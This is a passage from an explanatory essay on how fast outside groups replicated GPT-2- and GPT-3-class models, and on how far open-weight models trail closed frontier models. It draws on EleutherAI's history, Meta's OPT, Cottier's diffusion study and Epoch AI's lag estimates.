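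Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 openly. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that Leahy still had free access to Google's TPUs from his "previous GPT-2 misadventures". The volunteers lacked OpenAI's training text, so they built their own dataset, the Pile, with over 825 GB of text from 22 sources. In March 2021 they published GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which they had left unreleased for months because they considered them practice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. By the group's account, it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

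In January 2021, the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to lend EleutherAI enough GPUs, at no charge, to train a model of GPT-3's full size. A global chip shortage then delayed the hardware. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) described the model the group finally trained, which had 20 billion parameters and used 96 NVIDIA A100s. Each chip ran at 117 teraFLOPS, for a total of about 11 petaFLOPS. At that speed, GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ operations would have taken ten months of continuous training, while the 20B model took about two.

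EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, 21 months after GPT-3. Black and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-3 fully through OpenAI's paid service, but their partial comparisons suggest that GPT-NeoX-20B gained much more than GPT-3 models of similar size from seeing a few worked examples. These comparisons depend heavily on how answers are scored. On one common multiple-choice test, a tester can check the probability the model gives either to the correct letter or to the full text of the correct answer. EleutherAI found that switching from letters to text raised scores by about as much as enlarging a model from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

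Leahy, who had withheld his own model in 2019, was now a co-author of a paper that argued for release. Black and colleagues thought that safety researchers outside the large laboratories needed a model to study, and that companies and governments were far more likely than individuals to do large-scale harm. They pointed out that people who opposed releasing such models had no objection to using them. Their argument for release resembles the Grover team's, and it does not address the point about respecting other laboratories' delays that had persuaded Leahy in 2019.

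### Meta's OPT-175B and the other large models of 2022

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described the first explicit full-size copy of GPT-3. Meta trained the model on 992 A100 GPUs, using GPT-2's vocabulary, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM method of splitting layers across GPUs, and most of GPT-3's settings.

Although the recipe had already been tested, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of the run over two months. Several times the error began to climb, and the team had to lower the learning rate and resume from an earlier saved copy. At the speed the team reported, 3 × 10²³ operations would take 24 days without interruption.

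Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard tests of language understanding. Without worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten, did worse on three and gave erratic results on three that had very few questions. The team left two tests out of their averages because each seemed to favour one of the models. On one of these, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even by running GPT-3 itself, which suggests that the two teams had set up the test differently. The Brown group had run into the same problem with GPT-2. OPT-175B also produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and the team suspected that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training text were the cause.

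Anyone could download the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. Meta gave the largest only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence, much as the Grover team had done with Grover-Mega. Two other models of similar size soon followed.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | similar to the 6.7-billion version | anyone |
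| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | too small for a full comparison | anyone |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | about 2% lower accuracy over 14 tests | researchers, on request |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | similar in kind, but not clearly better | anyone |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu) | August 2022 | 130 billion | probably better | outsiders, perhaps with approval |

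The 2% figure and the verdicts on BLOOM and GLM-130B come from Ben Cottier, who studied how models like GPT-3 spread. The verdicts are his judgements, based on published results.

### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Cottier summarised his work in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on policy and philanthropy. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text in the same way as GPT-3, used its whole network for every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. He counted a model as a replication only if it had an identical design and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.

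DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so for another year outsiders could not know that anyone had caught up. OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, took 23 months and only just met the 2% rule.

Cottier later said that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication, after readers told him that people who had used both it and GPT-3 found OPT much worse in practice, regardless of its test scores. Without OPT-175B, he had no successful explicit replication of GPT-3 to report by the end of 2022, so the 23 months becomes a minimum. Of the 2019 copies of GPT-2, Leahy's model plainly fails Cottier's rule, and the Brown group's claim of "similar perplexities" is too vague to show whether OpenGPT-2 passes.

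He found that the largest obstacle was the cost of computing. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million. Much of the difference comes from OPT-175B's newer chips. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million.

Engineering skill came second, and Cottier thought that money could partly replace it. He estimated that with a computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3, because others could not have avoided expensive mistakes. With $10 million, he estimated, a team of about four people could have done it with two years of combined full-time experience training models of at least a billion parameters.

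Published detail mattered less than either. Every developer Cottier studied had disclosed its model's design and training settings. He estimated that these disclosures save a copier about 8% of the computing, and that GPT-3's published settings spared EleutherAI roughly a month of work. He also estimated that the lack of public training code added two months of work for EleutherAI and two weeks for Meta. These are guesses with wide ranges, and he wrote that many of his conclusions rest more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence.

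*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) described what had sped up replication, including CoreWeave's donation of computing and a €3 million grant from French public agencies for training BLOOM on a state supercomputer. Megatron-LM was part of the software behind OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and a model by AI21 Labs. Gokaslan of the Brown group had told another researcher that a high-school student could reproduce GPT-2 with NVIDIA's code and enough money.

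Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but according to Rethink Priorities, they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably its abilities would grow with size. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's existence brought their own efforts forward by six months, with a range of one to 18. By publishing its results, OpenAI therefore gave its strongest competitors the most valuable information, and keeping the weights secret protected little from them.

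### Open-weight models since 2023

Attempts to copy a specific model became rare after 2022, and researchers began measuring how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson put the average since January at four months, or 8 index points.

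The lag on a given day is the time since the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly ahead of the best open-weight model available on that day. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November, had scored 153.5. Judged by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the closed models of mid-November and was five months behind.

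Epoch's four-month figure is based on a looser rule. Because scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the test results. They count an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

The real gap is probably wider. Epoch AI warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, which compared the two kinds of test, estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to the 2026 figures, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

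Other measurements vary by task and date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51. The best closed model scored 60 at the time. Individual lags can also be much longer than the average. Meta's Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. DeepSeek's R1, the first strong open model that reasons at length before answering, came four months after OpenAI's but did not fully match it.

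### Why the lags measure different things

The length of the lag depends on when counting starts. GPT-2's lag runs from its announcement to the first outside model of the same size. Kimi K2.6, which appears to be the first open-weight model to outscore GPT-5, came eight and a half months after GPT-5's announcement. Epoch's method gives a lag of about five months for the same model, because it starts counting only when a clearly better model appears, and GPT-5 was still among the best available until November.

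The delay also depends on whether a group copies a published design. Those that do, such as the Brown group and Meta, cannot start until the original is announced, and they depend on how much its developer disclosed. DeepMind could build Gopher from its own experience and needed from OpenAI only the evidence that larger models performed better. Its seven-month delay measures how quickly a well-equipped rival reacts, and would have been shorter or even negative if DeepMind had decided to scale up earlier.

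A third route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can begin once the stronger model goes on sale, even if its maker has disclosed little about its design. In 2019, distillers had few answers to train on because outsiders could not send questions to the withheld GPT-2. By April 2026, Epoch AI had devoted a newsletter to whether distillation and similar methods let Chinese and open-model companies compete with the frontier. Epoch's lag figures do not separate distilled models from independent ones.

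Developers decide separately whether to publish a model's weights, and may do so long after training or never. Grover-Mega existed for more than three months before anyone could download it, and Gopher never became public. The original developer can also shorten the lag. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Such a release improves the best open-weight model without any outside replication, so the lag partly depends on companies' generosity and commercial strategy.

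### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-5 compared

| | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders knew | design, some settings, weights of smaller versions | design and settings, no weights | neither size nor training settings |
| Operations in training | 2 to 4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
| First outside match | 3.5 months, by size (Grover-Mega) | 7 months, by scores (Gopher) | 3 months, by index (Gemini 3 Pro) |
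| First match with public weights | 6 months (OpenGPT-2) | 23 months for researchers (OPT-175B), 26 for everyone (BLOOM) | 8.5 months (Kimi K2.6) |

GPT-3 stands out in the table for the long wait before public weights, though large companies caught up with it quickly. The cost of computing explains much of this. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run is nearly 300 times Karpathy's $43,000 for GPT-2. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company, independent group or state laboratory had, on its own, built a publicly known model of GPT-3's class in the two years after GPT-3. In 2019, two students at Brown built a model of GPT-2's class within six months of GPT-2's announcement.

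The computation needed has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's January 2026 model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, at least 1,500 times as many as GPT-2. At the speed and rental price of the chips that trained nanochat that month, the run would cost roughly $10 million, about the same as GPT-3's, though it took nearly 20 times as many operations. Falling prices have therefore helped companies that can spend millions keep up, but have helped volunteers with borrowed machines much less.

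The number of groups able to match a frontier model has fallen less than the sums of money involved suggest. At least seven outside teams trained models of GPT-2's size or larger within nine months. In Epoch's table, at least five other developers matched or passed GPT-5 within nine months: Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba. All five are companies with large budgets, whereas the 2019 teams included students and a university laboratory.

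The biggest change is that laboratories have become more secretive. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the leading laboratories would publish less, and Epoch's table supports that prediction. The table marks its figure for GPT-5's training as speculative and has no figure for several of Anthropic's and Google's models. Outsiders cannot copy GPT-5's design the way the Brown group copied GPT-2's, because OpenAI has not published it. Laboratories have also delayed announcing their models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Lags counted from publication therefore understate how far ahead a developer was.

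Some things have not changed since GPT-2. Small groups still depend on others to lend them computing power, as EleutherAI did with CoreWeave, and outsiders still build on code that larger companies publish. Test scores are still an unreliable sign that a copy is as good as the original, as OPT-175B's users found. But a beginner can no longer expect to match a leading model by working from a published paper. Even with Leahy's experience, free access to chips and GPT-3's settings, EleutherAI stopped at a ninth of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI wrote that by the end of 2022 its model had gone from the largest that anyone could download to a three-way tie for sixth.
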